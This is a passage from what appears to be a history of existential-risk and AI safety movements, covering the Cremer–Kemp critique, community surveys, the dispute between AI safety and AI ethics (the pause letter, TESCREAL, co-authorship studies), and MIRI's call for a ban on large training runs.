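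Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field's attitude to bans. Its best-known books treated stopping a technology as infeasible or undesirable, and preferred "differential technological development", or speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why such fine control would be easier than a simple ban. They cited a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seemed to have curtailed further research, though weather weapons may have been easier to give up than a technology from which companies expect to make fortunes. They also noticed that researchers who were willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology rarely suggested stopping AI, and suspected that this was because the techno-utopian future needed AI. They could not prove the motive, but the question was a good one, and some of the field's leading figures later changed their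 minds about a ban.

Cremer and Kemp's last worry was that fear of extinction could justify almost anything. They cited a 2019 article in which Bostrom discussed making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, but only if some future invention made mass destruction easy. An autocrat might not wait for such an invention. Nuclear weapons had set a discouraging precedent, since the danger of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

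They recommended that researchers separate the science of catastrophes from the ethics of the far future, state their assumptions openly, and learn from specialists in climate and disaster risk. They also wanted the field to recruit a more diverse group of people. Their most demanding proposal was that researchers submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for approval.

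### The paper's reception

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining work she and Kemp had ever written. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding, and some had tried to prevent publication. She did not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified.

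Funders denied this in the comments. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, said he was sorry to hear about the episode and offered to find money for more critical work. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for that organisation, and the head of another fund said it was interested in funding critiques.

These promises have some value, because a funder would be embarrassed to break a public promise. But researchers may keep quiet even if nobody would have punished them. One commenter stayed anonymous for fear of never getting a job or a grant from the movement's organisations. In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that the Singularity Institute's donors were silent while its objectors spoke up. Cremer described the reverse, with her supporters thanking her privately and asking not to be named.

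In a later argument with anonymous critics, a researcher who had also published criticism asked which critics had suffered for it. The anonymous critics replied that there would be few examples because fear had stopped people from publishing. The reply is logical, but it makes the claim very hard to check from public evidence. A confidential survey of researchers would be a better test.

Other readers criticised the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it tried to cover too much and often asserted its points without arguing for them. Rubi asked whether none of the 20 reviewers could supply a case for differential technological development. Cremer answered that such arguments existed, but that no peer-reviewed evidence justified making the idea a cornerstone of policy. She added that the paper was meant to be more like a research agenda, listing unanswered questions. This defence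 is only partly convincing, because the paper also concluded that the techno-utopian approach was too flawed and risky to rely on.

### What the surveys show

Cremer and Kemp described the field as concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area but gave no figures on its members. Surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers provide figures for two communities from which the field recruits.

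| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 558 |
| Men | 69% | 76% |
| Women | 26% | 15% |
| White | 75% | 79% (non-Hispanic only) |
| Median age | 31 | 29 |
| Education | About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 | About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree |
| Politics | 70% left or centre-left, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 4.5% right or centre-right | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat, 2% conservative |

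Neither LessWrong's survey respondents nor effective altruists are very representative of the world's population. Half of the LessWrong respondents lived in the United States and 2 per cent in India, which has more than four times as many people. The *EA Survey 2024* found the largest concentrations of effective altruists in London and the Bay Area.

The figure on ethics best supports Cremer and Kemp's argument. About 64 per cent of LessWrong's respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, compared with fewer than a quarter of philosophers in the survey Cremer and Kemp had cited. The figures on politics fit older complaints less well. Libertarians, whom Hughes had accused of dominating organised transhumanism, were a quarter of LessWrong's respondents but a small minority of effective altruists.

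People with similar backgrounds can also disagree. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, more than a third of respondents in 2024 rated climate change a near-top priority, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding.

All these figures come from people who chose to answer. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of an earlier survey, explains that many effective altruists do not respond, that the membership keeps changing, and that there is no complete list of members to compare the sample with. If women were 35 per cent of the movement and men were one and a half times as likely to respond, the survey would show about 26 per cent women, as it did in 2024. If the movement had equal numbers of men and women, men would have to be 2.6 times as likely to respond to produce the 2024 results. Differences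 in response rates could easily exaggerate the imbalance, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6 per cent of the 3,567 respondents were on the left. When that share fell to 70 per cent two years later, one reader suspected that scandals had driven leftists away. The surveyors checked by following the people they could identify in both years. Of 228 who had called themselves "left" in 2022, 61 chose "centre-left" in 2024, and people on the left were not noticeably more likely than centrists to drop out of the sample. Much of the fall was therefore probably due to the same people describing themselves differently.

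A large sample does not remove such problems. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew on 5,975 readers of a blog popular with rationalists. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compared these readers with the American public, using answers to different questions about AI. The readers, who were asked about existential risk, at first seemed less worried than the public, who were asked about losing jobs to AI. The author also warned that an AI had written much of the analysis code.

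Most people who answer these surveys are not existential-risk researchers either. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports on one survey of AI safety researchers and another of effective altruists, but the two together had only about 375 participants.

### The study of AI safety's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal First Monday, tried to explain how a community's members come to share beliefs, which surveys that count them do not. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a community decides what it knows. The paper first traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It then examines four ways the resulting community develops and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts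 about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. For instance, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that ranks it highly, and enter a competition judged by people who took the same route. An outsider's objection might never reach the student, even if nobody deliberately excludes outsiders.

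The study is a qualitative description, and it deliberately leaves parallel communities, such as researchers on present-day harms from AI, mostly unexamined. It therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which also have forums, prizes and careers advisers. Explaining how a belief spread also does not show that it is false. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on the study, cites a warning about machines dominating people that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960, long before effective altruism existed.

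The study appeared in an issue whose editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Hendrix (2024) quotes this argument in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* was more ambivalent, suggesting that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

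### Expertise and consent

An unrepresentative group can be right. Volcanologists are not representative of the public, for example, but averaging in the guesses of randomly chosen people would not improve their eruption forecasts. Cremer and Kemp accepted this in principle, but cited theoretical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group whose members are individually more able but think alike.

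A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose each expert's estimate has an error with variance 1, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ* because they read the same books and know the same people. The average of *n* experts' estimates then has an error variance of

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

If *ρ* is 0.5, the variance for 100 experts is 0.505, slightly higher than the 0.5 for two experts whose errors are independent. Agreement among 100 researchers would then be much weaker evidence than it seems.

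If members of the public make errors five times as large as the experts', each error has a variance of 25. If those errors are independent, the average of 100 people has a variance of 0.25, and the public is more accurate than the experts. But if the errors are also correlated at 0.5, the variance is about 12.6 and the experts are far more accurate. The second case seems more likely for AI, since most people learn about it from the same news stories and films. This supports recruiting experts from different disciplines and countries much more strongly than it supports letting the public estimate probabilities.

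Cremer and Kemp have the stronger case when the question is which risks are acceptable, and their case is close to the one Hibbard made in 2003. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an earlier paper about physics experiments, argued that scientists' personal standards for an acceptable risk of catastrophe might not represent the views of the public or even of risk experts. Two people can agree that a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it. Knowledge of computer science does not settle that disagreement, and everyone would bear the risk.

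Rubi objected that the paper never considered how a democratic process could include future generations, who cannot vote or sit in an assembly. Cremer and Kemp could reply that living people have enough reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill them too. They cited surveys and assemblies in which citizens wanted stronger action on climate change.

But the interests of living people and future people can conflict. For example, voters might each expect 40 more years of life and believe that a superintelligence has a 75 per cent chance of giving them 200 more years and a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately. Purely selfish voters might take this gamble because it would give them 150 more years on average, although it would put every later generation at risk. Yudkowsky's early case for haste, which weighed the lives of people then dying of old age, had a similar structure.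 An assembly could appoint members to speak for future people, but somebody would have to choose those members and decide what future people want. Experts who claim to speak for the future have the same problem.

### What became of the proposed reforms

Cremer and Kemp's main evidence that citizens' assemblies work came from climate policy, where assemblies had recommended wide-ranging changes, including laws against large-scale destruction of the environment. These results suggest that ordinary people can take a long-term danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has observed, such as superintelligence. The main existential-risk institutes did not adopt the proposal to hold their recommendations until citizens approved them.

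In her post Cremer had gone further than the paper, calling for effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and give ordinary members some control over grants. She later wrote a longer list, divided into reforms she wanted the movement to hire someone to implement and others she thought needed more study. The case for safeguards looked stronger after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest donors, FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Yet *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* called it surprising that her recommendations had received so little public discussion.

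One objection to sharing control of grants was that the money belonged to the donors. Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that interviewed Cremer and Kemp that February, linked to a post making this argument. A movement cannot vote to break up a private foundation, but its organisations can look for other donors. If each funder has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting good work because it dislikes the conclusion, the chance that three funders judging independently will all reject it is 2.7 per cent (0.3³). This benefit disappears if the funders defer to one another.

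Open criticism was the easiest reform to try. In 2022 effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety researchers what big mistakes their community had made, and told them to rely on their own judgement rather than others'. Cremer and Kemp's paper *Democratising Risk*, which some of their colleagues had wanted to stop, became a 50-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024). Critics had more places to publish, but donors and directors still decided whether to act on the criticism.

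Attempts to diversify the membership did not clearly succeed. Women made up 29.3 per cent of respondents to the effective altruism survey in 2022 and 26.3 per cent in 2024. The proportion of women was higher among the newest members than in earlier cohorts, but this could mean either that the movement was recruiting more women or that women were more likely than men to leave after a few years.

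## The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Cremer and Kemp criticised existential-risk research from inside the field. AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of low-paid workers who label data, criticised it more harshly. They study the same systems as AI safety researchers, and many people in both groups want stricter rules for the companies that build them. AI ethics researchers look like much easier partners for the singularitarians' successors than trade unions or development charities, so the two groups' failure to work together needs explaining.

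### The pause letter and the statement on extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's argument that choices such as whether to automate all jobs, or to risk losing control of civilisation, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that, a year later, more than 30,000 people had signed it.

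In its letter, FLI cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper warned of the harm that could come from ever-larger "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Its authors did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter promoted priorities that suited FLI's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

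Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded, published a joint reply by Gebru and her co-authors. They accused FLI of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" tricked people into trusting chatbots and shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for what their products generate.

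Bender, Gebru and their colleagues agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants who face automated border controls. Hibbard had called for the public's consent in 2003 but had not said which members of the public had the most at stake.

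The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the effects on jobs, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. But it thought its critics were overlooking how fast AI was improving. Nobody knew how far AI could improve, it wrote, and researchers had already shown that a model meant for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons.

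Each side overstated its case against the other. The four authors wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, yet they praised its proposal to watermark synthetic media, which was on their own list of those harms. They also dismissed machines with "human-competitive intelligence" as hypothetical. Like Carrico's similar dismissal in 2007, this has become harder to defend. But their complaint about concentrated power has become more serious as the companies' systems have improved.

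The policies were compatible, since a government could have required both a pause and the disclosure of training data. The four authors refused to support a joint campaign, but FLI had offered them little role in it. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter cited research by the four authors, which made an invitation to sign the finished text an especially weak offer of cooperation.

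That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* was glad that Bill McKibben had signed the statement, and thought its simplicity made a broad coalition easier. McKibben had appeared at the first Singularity Summit as an opponent, so his signature is some evidence that the subject could unite former adversaries. But the one-sentence statement did not commit anyone to a law or even a delay, so the head of an AI company who planned to keep building could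 sign it alongside a campaigner who hoped to stop him. It also did not mention discrimination, surveillance or labour, so AI ethics researchers had little reason to sign.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a footnote to their reply, Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors objected that FLI had listed eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity, as only "potentially catastrophic". Gebru was already interested in the connection between eugenics and artificial general intelligence (AGI). She and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, tried to explain why so many people wanted to build AGI. They published their answer in the journal First Monday in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes it.

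TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is the hope that intelligent beings will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because someone like Bostrom had ties to nearly all these movements and listing them every time made the article unmanageable.

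Torres described singularitarianism as a version of transhumanism that especially emphasizes the Singularity. This is close to the looser sense of the word. It leaves out the activism in Yudkowsky's definition and his rule against a private Singularity.

Gebru and Torres claim that the wish to build AGI descends from eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their article. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and its followers encouraged people with "desirable" traits to have children and tried to prevent others from having any. The second came after genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Torres says first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism in the early twentieth century, and that it merged with the newer methods in the late 1980s. The extropians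 then organised it as a movement, and the singularitarians grew out of their mailing list.

This line of descent is real, but the aims changed. Eugenicists wanted to decide who should be born, while Yudkowsky wanted a Singularity that would let everyone now alive live forever. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it does harm. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which AI ethics researchers use to detect discrimination.

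Evidence about present attitudes would be more relevant. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, classism and contempt for disabled people of the first wave of eugenics are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They quote offensive remarks by leading figures, point to approving citations of the political scientist Charles Murray, whose work they consider racist, and criticise a preoccupation with IQ. The quotations show that some prominent people made such remarks, but not how common these views are, or whether they are more common in the movement than among other academics and investors. The preoccupation with intelligence is easier to confirm, for example in Yudkowsky's essay on competent elites, although he deplored the inequality he described.

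Gebru and Torres claim that people who hold these beliefs drive the race to build AGI. They name Musk, Thiel, Altman, Tallinn and several other current or former billionaires, who have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. Thiel's early investment in DeepMind gives the claim some support. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share the beliefs.

It is harder to show that the beliefs still drive the race. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors blamed the race on "the profit motive". Both explanations could be true at different times. Believers may have started the first companies when AGI looked like a bad investment, and ordinary investors may have taken over once it looked like a good one. In that case, companies would probably continue the race even if every believer left.

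Torres divides the movement into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it probably will. Both groups envision a future in which people become digital, immortal and far more intelligent, and they differ mainly over this probability. That difference can matter more than the shared vision, because people who want the same outcome will disagree about whether to go ahead if only some of them expect disaster.

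Gebru and Torres support their moral claim, that nobody should try to build AGI, with a practical reason that does not depend on eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Suppose a program that looks for tumours makes no serious mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen scans. If it made such mistakes as often as once in 1,000 scans, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so its makers can be fairly confident that its error rate is lower. This holds only if the scans resemble those that hospitals will use, and nobody can draw a similarly representative sample of the tasks people might give a machine that is supposed to do anything.

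Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in his smiley-face argument against Hibbard. In both cases the test leaves out the situations in which the machine might do the most damage. Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes. MIRI, the singularitarians' most direct successor, eventually concluded that governments should ban superintelligence. On this question, DAIR and MIRI are closer to each other than either is to the AI companies.

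Gebru had another reason to reject any partnership. She and Torres argue that calling AGI a safety problem lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while they centralise power and release unsafe products. Earlier critics had complained that singularitarians kept apart from everyone else, but Gebru objected that she could no longer avoid their successors. In the Truthdig discussion she said that people with these beliefs had once been on the fringe of AI, but later controlled so much of the funding that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

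The science journalist Adam Becker argued in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* that plans for superintelligence and space colonies rest on bad science and help technology billionaires justify their power.

### Replies to the thesis

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepted part of the TESCREAL thesis. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that AI will transform the world and that humanity's descendants should spread through the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything. The acronym can therefore help outsiders notice assumptions that insiders no longer mention.

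Brennan mainly objected that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also thought that Torres mistook thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better if one person were tortured for fifty years than if an unimaginably large number of people each got a speck of dust in the eye. Philosophers have long argued about repugnant choices like this, and Torres had found little evidence that anyone was acting on them.

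Brennan then argued that the dispute about priorities is really about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while people who do not will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

This is true of some comparisons but not of the one that divides AI safety from AI ethics. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in 1,000, and the median estimate for superintelligent AI in the 2008 Oxford survey was 5 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that means 8 million expected deaths from extinction by climate change and 400 million by AI. Counting future people multiplies both figures by the same amount, so AI remains 50 times as important.

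Discrimination by an AI system does not cause extinction, so counting future people does not increase its importance in the same way. Someone who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone should expect 8,000 deaths, and could reasonably think that wrongful arrests and lost benefits matter more. If they also count the 10¹⁶ future people in Cremer and Kemp's low estimate, the expected loss rises to 10 billion lives and extinction becomes the higher priority. The decision to count future people therefore affects priorities much more for those who think the risk is tiny than for those who think it is large.

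Brennan said that no significant number of people devote themselves to AI because of a minute probability. But more than ten years earlier, an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference had told Gebru that even a minuscule chance of hostile superintelligence made AI the most important cause, because so many people might live in the future. The Singularity Institute had rejected this kind of argument when Karnofsky interviewed its staff, so at least some of the movement's leaders agreed with Brennan.

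Finally, Brennan accused Torres of utopianism in turn. Torres had called for people to slow or halt technological innovation and to stop trying to control nature, and Brennan asked what would happen to premature babies and people who need ventilators. This is a strong objection to Torres's alternative. But Brennan was answering Torres rather than Gebru, who had asked only for well-defined systems and accountable companies. The essay also says little about eugenics or whether anyone can test an AGI. Brennan did agree that more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16" should help to shape the future.

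James Hughes also objected, although he had long criticised the singularitarians himself. Bungacast interviewed him and the researcher Eli Sennesh, his co-author on the article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They argued that critics who blame a toxic bundle of philosophies on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites reason like conspiracy theorists, and that the left needs a futurism of its own. The comparison is unfair to the extent that the overlaps are public and easy to check, since most of the seven labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It is fairer as a criticism of treating a large, quarrelsome group as one actor.

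Another reply, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, traced the critics' own language about false paradises to early and mid-twentieth-century Christian theology. This argument has the same weakness as the historical part of the thesis, because a criticism can come from theology and still be correct.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists a simpler charge of elitism among the complaints from AI ethics, which is that elites focus on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Mitchell's remark about privilege implies much the same. The charge may explain why comfortable people notice the risk of extinction and overlook biased software, but it does not show that the risk isn't real. Extinction would kill gig workers too, and they have little influence over whether companies take the risk.

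### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched terms from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed.

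They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors in the same category. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners from the two groups at random, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so researchers prefer to work with their own side. But another 2,328 authors, 51 per cent of the total, were mixed, meaning that they had done some work on both subjects, although matching a few keywords is a low standard for this.

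Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the two communities depend on a handful of go-betweens to connect them. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and checked whether it ran through the best-connected people. They compared the results with two artificial networks, one with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random and one where each author kept the same number of links but the links themselves were scrambled.

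| Share of shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors (about 46 people) | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors (about 228 people) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Even with the labels shuffled, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 86.4 per cent of the chains, which makes the real figures less striking. A few prolific people connect the whole network, so most of this dependence on them is unrelated to the dispute between safety and ethics.

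Another result is better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, about a fifth less than the 21.5 per cent connected when the labels were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller compared the network only with randomised versions of it, so their results do not show whether the gap is wider than the one between, say, computer vision and linguistics. People may also write separately because they have different skills, rather than because anyone refused to cooperate.

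Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what researchers write about one another. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores sorted the papers into four groups:

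| | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little engagement and little combination | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation: engagement that rejects the other field's approach | 1.5% (26 papers) | 0.3% (6 papers) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: both sets of concerns, but little engagement | 1.4% (24 papers) | 2.7% (48 papers) |
| Critical bridging: engagement that combines the two | 1.2% (21 papers) | 2.1% (38 papers) |

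Open hostility was rare, and most of it came from the ethics side. Some ethics papers argued, for example, that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to mention ethical concerns, but often only in passing. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the disagreement, but their scores cannot show whether it was deliberate. A paper about noise in medical images counts as disengaged simply because its authors had no reason to mention the dispute. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement was moderate at best, and it became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements. Still,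 the small number of hostile papers suggests that the quarrel is much fiercer in open letters and on social media than in the research.

Researchers who worked across the two fields mostly discussed values and governance rather than engineering, and most often the question of whose values an AI should follow. About 30 per cent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, a standard subject in AI safety.

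### Proposals for joint work

Several researchers had tried to reconcile the two groups years before the pause letter. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that the dispute between people who worried about present AI and those who worried about future AI was a distraction. He thought many AI developers cared more about intellectual challenge than about society, and he wanted both groups to unite against that problem. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that the line between near-term and long-term concerns was blurred, since decisions about today's systems affect what comes later.

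Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most practical suggestion in 2021. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from legal scholarship, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, one group might want companies to disclose their training data because it would reveal whose artwork they had taken, and another because it would reveal dangerous knowledge about viruses. The two groups could support disclosure without agreeing about the future of humanity. Such agreement was difficult in 2023. The four authors agreed with some of the recommendations in FLI's letter, but replied that its language did more harm than those recommendations did good. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to bridge the split but did not stay neutral about the letter; CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that he signed it.

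In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) proposed a broader definition of AI safety. They thought that tying the field to existential risk could exclude researchers who want safe systems but doubt the predictions of extinction, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn doubters against useful safety measures. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an everyday engineering problem. But they searched for words such as "safe" and "robust", which would have turned up papers by many engineers who had never thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community. The review therefore shows that AI safety could be a broad field, but not that these researchers already consider themselves colleagues.

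Later proposals were more specific. Roytburg and Miller suggested tests that a model could pass only by both resisting misuse and treating social groups fairly. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, could also help auditors find bias, and the methods that ethics researchers use to consult affected people could help safety researchers decide which values to teach a machine.

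In their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended studying how safeguards interfere with one another. Filters that reduce abusive language, for instance, can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. A safety team might record such a filter as a success and an ethics team might record it as a failure, but both teams need to know about both effects. They also pointed out that the two fields largely agree that competition between developers undermines safety. Among papers that bridged the fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, but few from AI ethics did.

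Each side has reasons not to cooperate. Many ethics researchers think that attention, money and political time are limited, and that the risk of extinction gets more than its share. Whether this is true depends on how far the total can grow. Suppose a parliament spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If warnings about extinction take half of those hours, present harms lose 10. But if the warnings also raise the total to 60 hours, half of that leaves 30 for present harms, a gain of 10. FLI claimed that its pause letter had helped work on AI ethics in this way, reporting that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. FLI was not a neutral judge of its own letter, and one example does not show what usually happens.

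Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as complaining that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The criticism is sometimes fair, but it does not apply to the demands in the reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, since a company can easily tell whether it has published its training data. The early singularitarians also had no full specification of a Friendly AI and did not consider that a reason to drop the subject.

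Some researchers have sensible reasons to refuse cooperation. Someone who believes that the AGI project is illegitimate cannot honestly join a programme to make it safe, just as an opponent of nuclear power might refuse to help design a better reactor. But the opponent of nuclear power can still support inspections of existing reactors, and a critic of AGI can support independent audits alongside people who fear extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts and whose money shapes the debate, and that a forced compromise might weaken regulation. They recommend shared work on particular problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should merge.

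By 2026 the two fields shared at least one professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members and praised the association as a first act of unification. They noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, and suggested sessions requiring technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

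The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had meanwhile begun to do more work on present-day harms. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. That September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty to control autonomous weapons. Both projects dealt with the kind of harm that the "Stochastic Parrots" statement had accused FLI of ignoring, but FLI's partners were governments and humanitarian organisations instead of AI ethics researchers.

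## From opposing regulation to campaigning for a treaty with new allies, 2021–2026

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, turned to governments only after losing hope in its own research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed with an invited group what anyone could still do about AGI. The published transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, omits most of their names, and its preface quotes Soares's estimate of an 85 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. Late that year Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

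In March 2023 he put his case to the public in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. People can usually learn from a disaster and try again, he argued, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that went wrong. He thought that if AI companies had to meet even the engineering standards for a road bridge, the whole field would have to close the next day. He wanted governments to impose an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most capable models. FLI's letter had asked for a six-month pause. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

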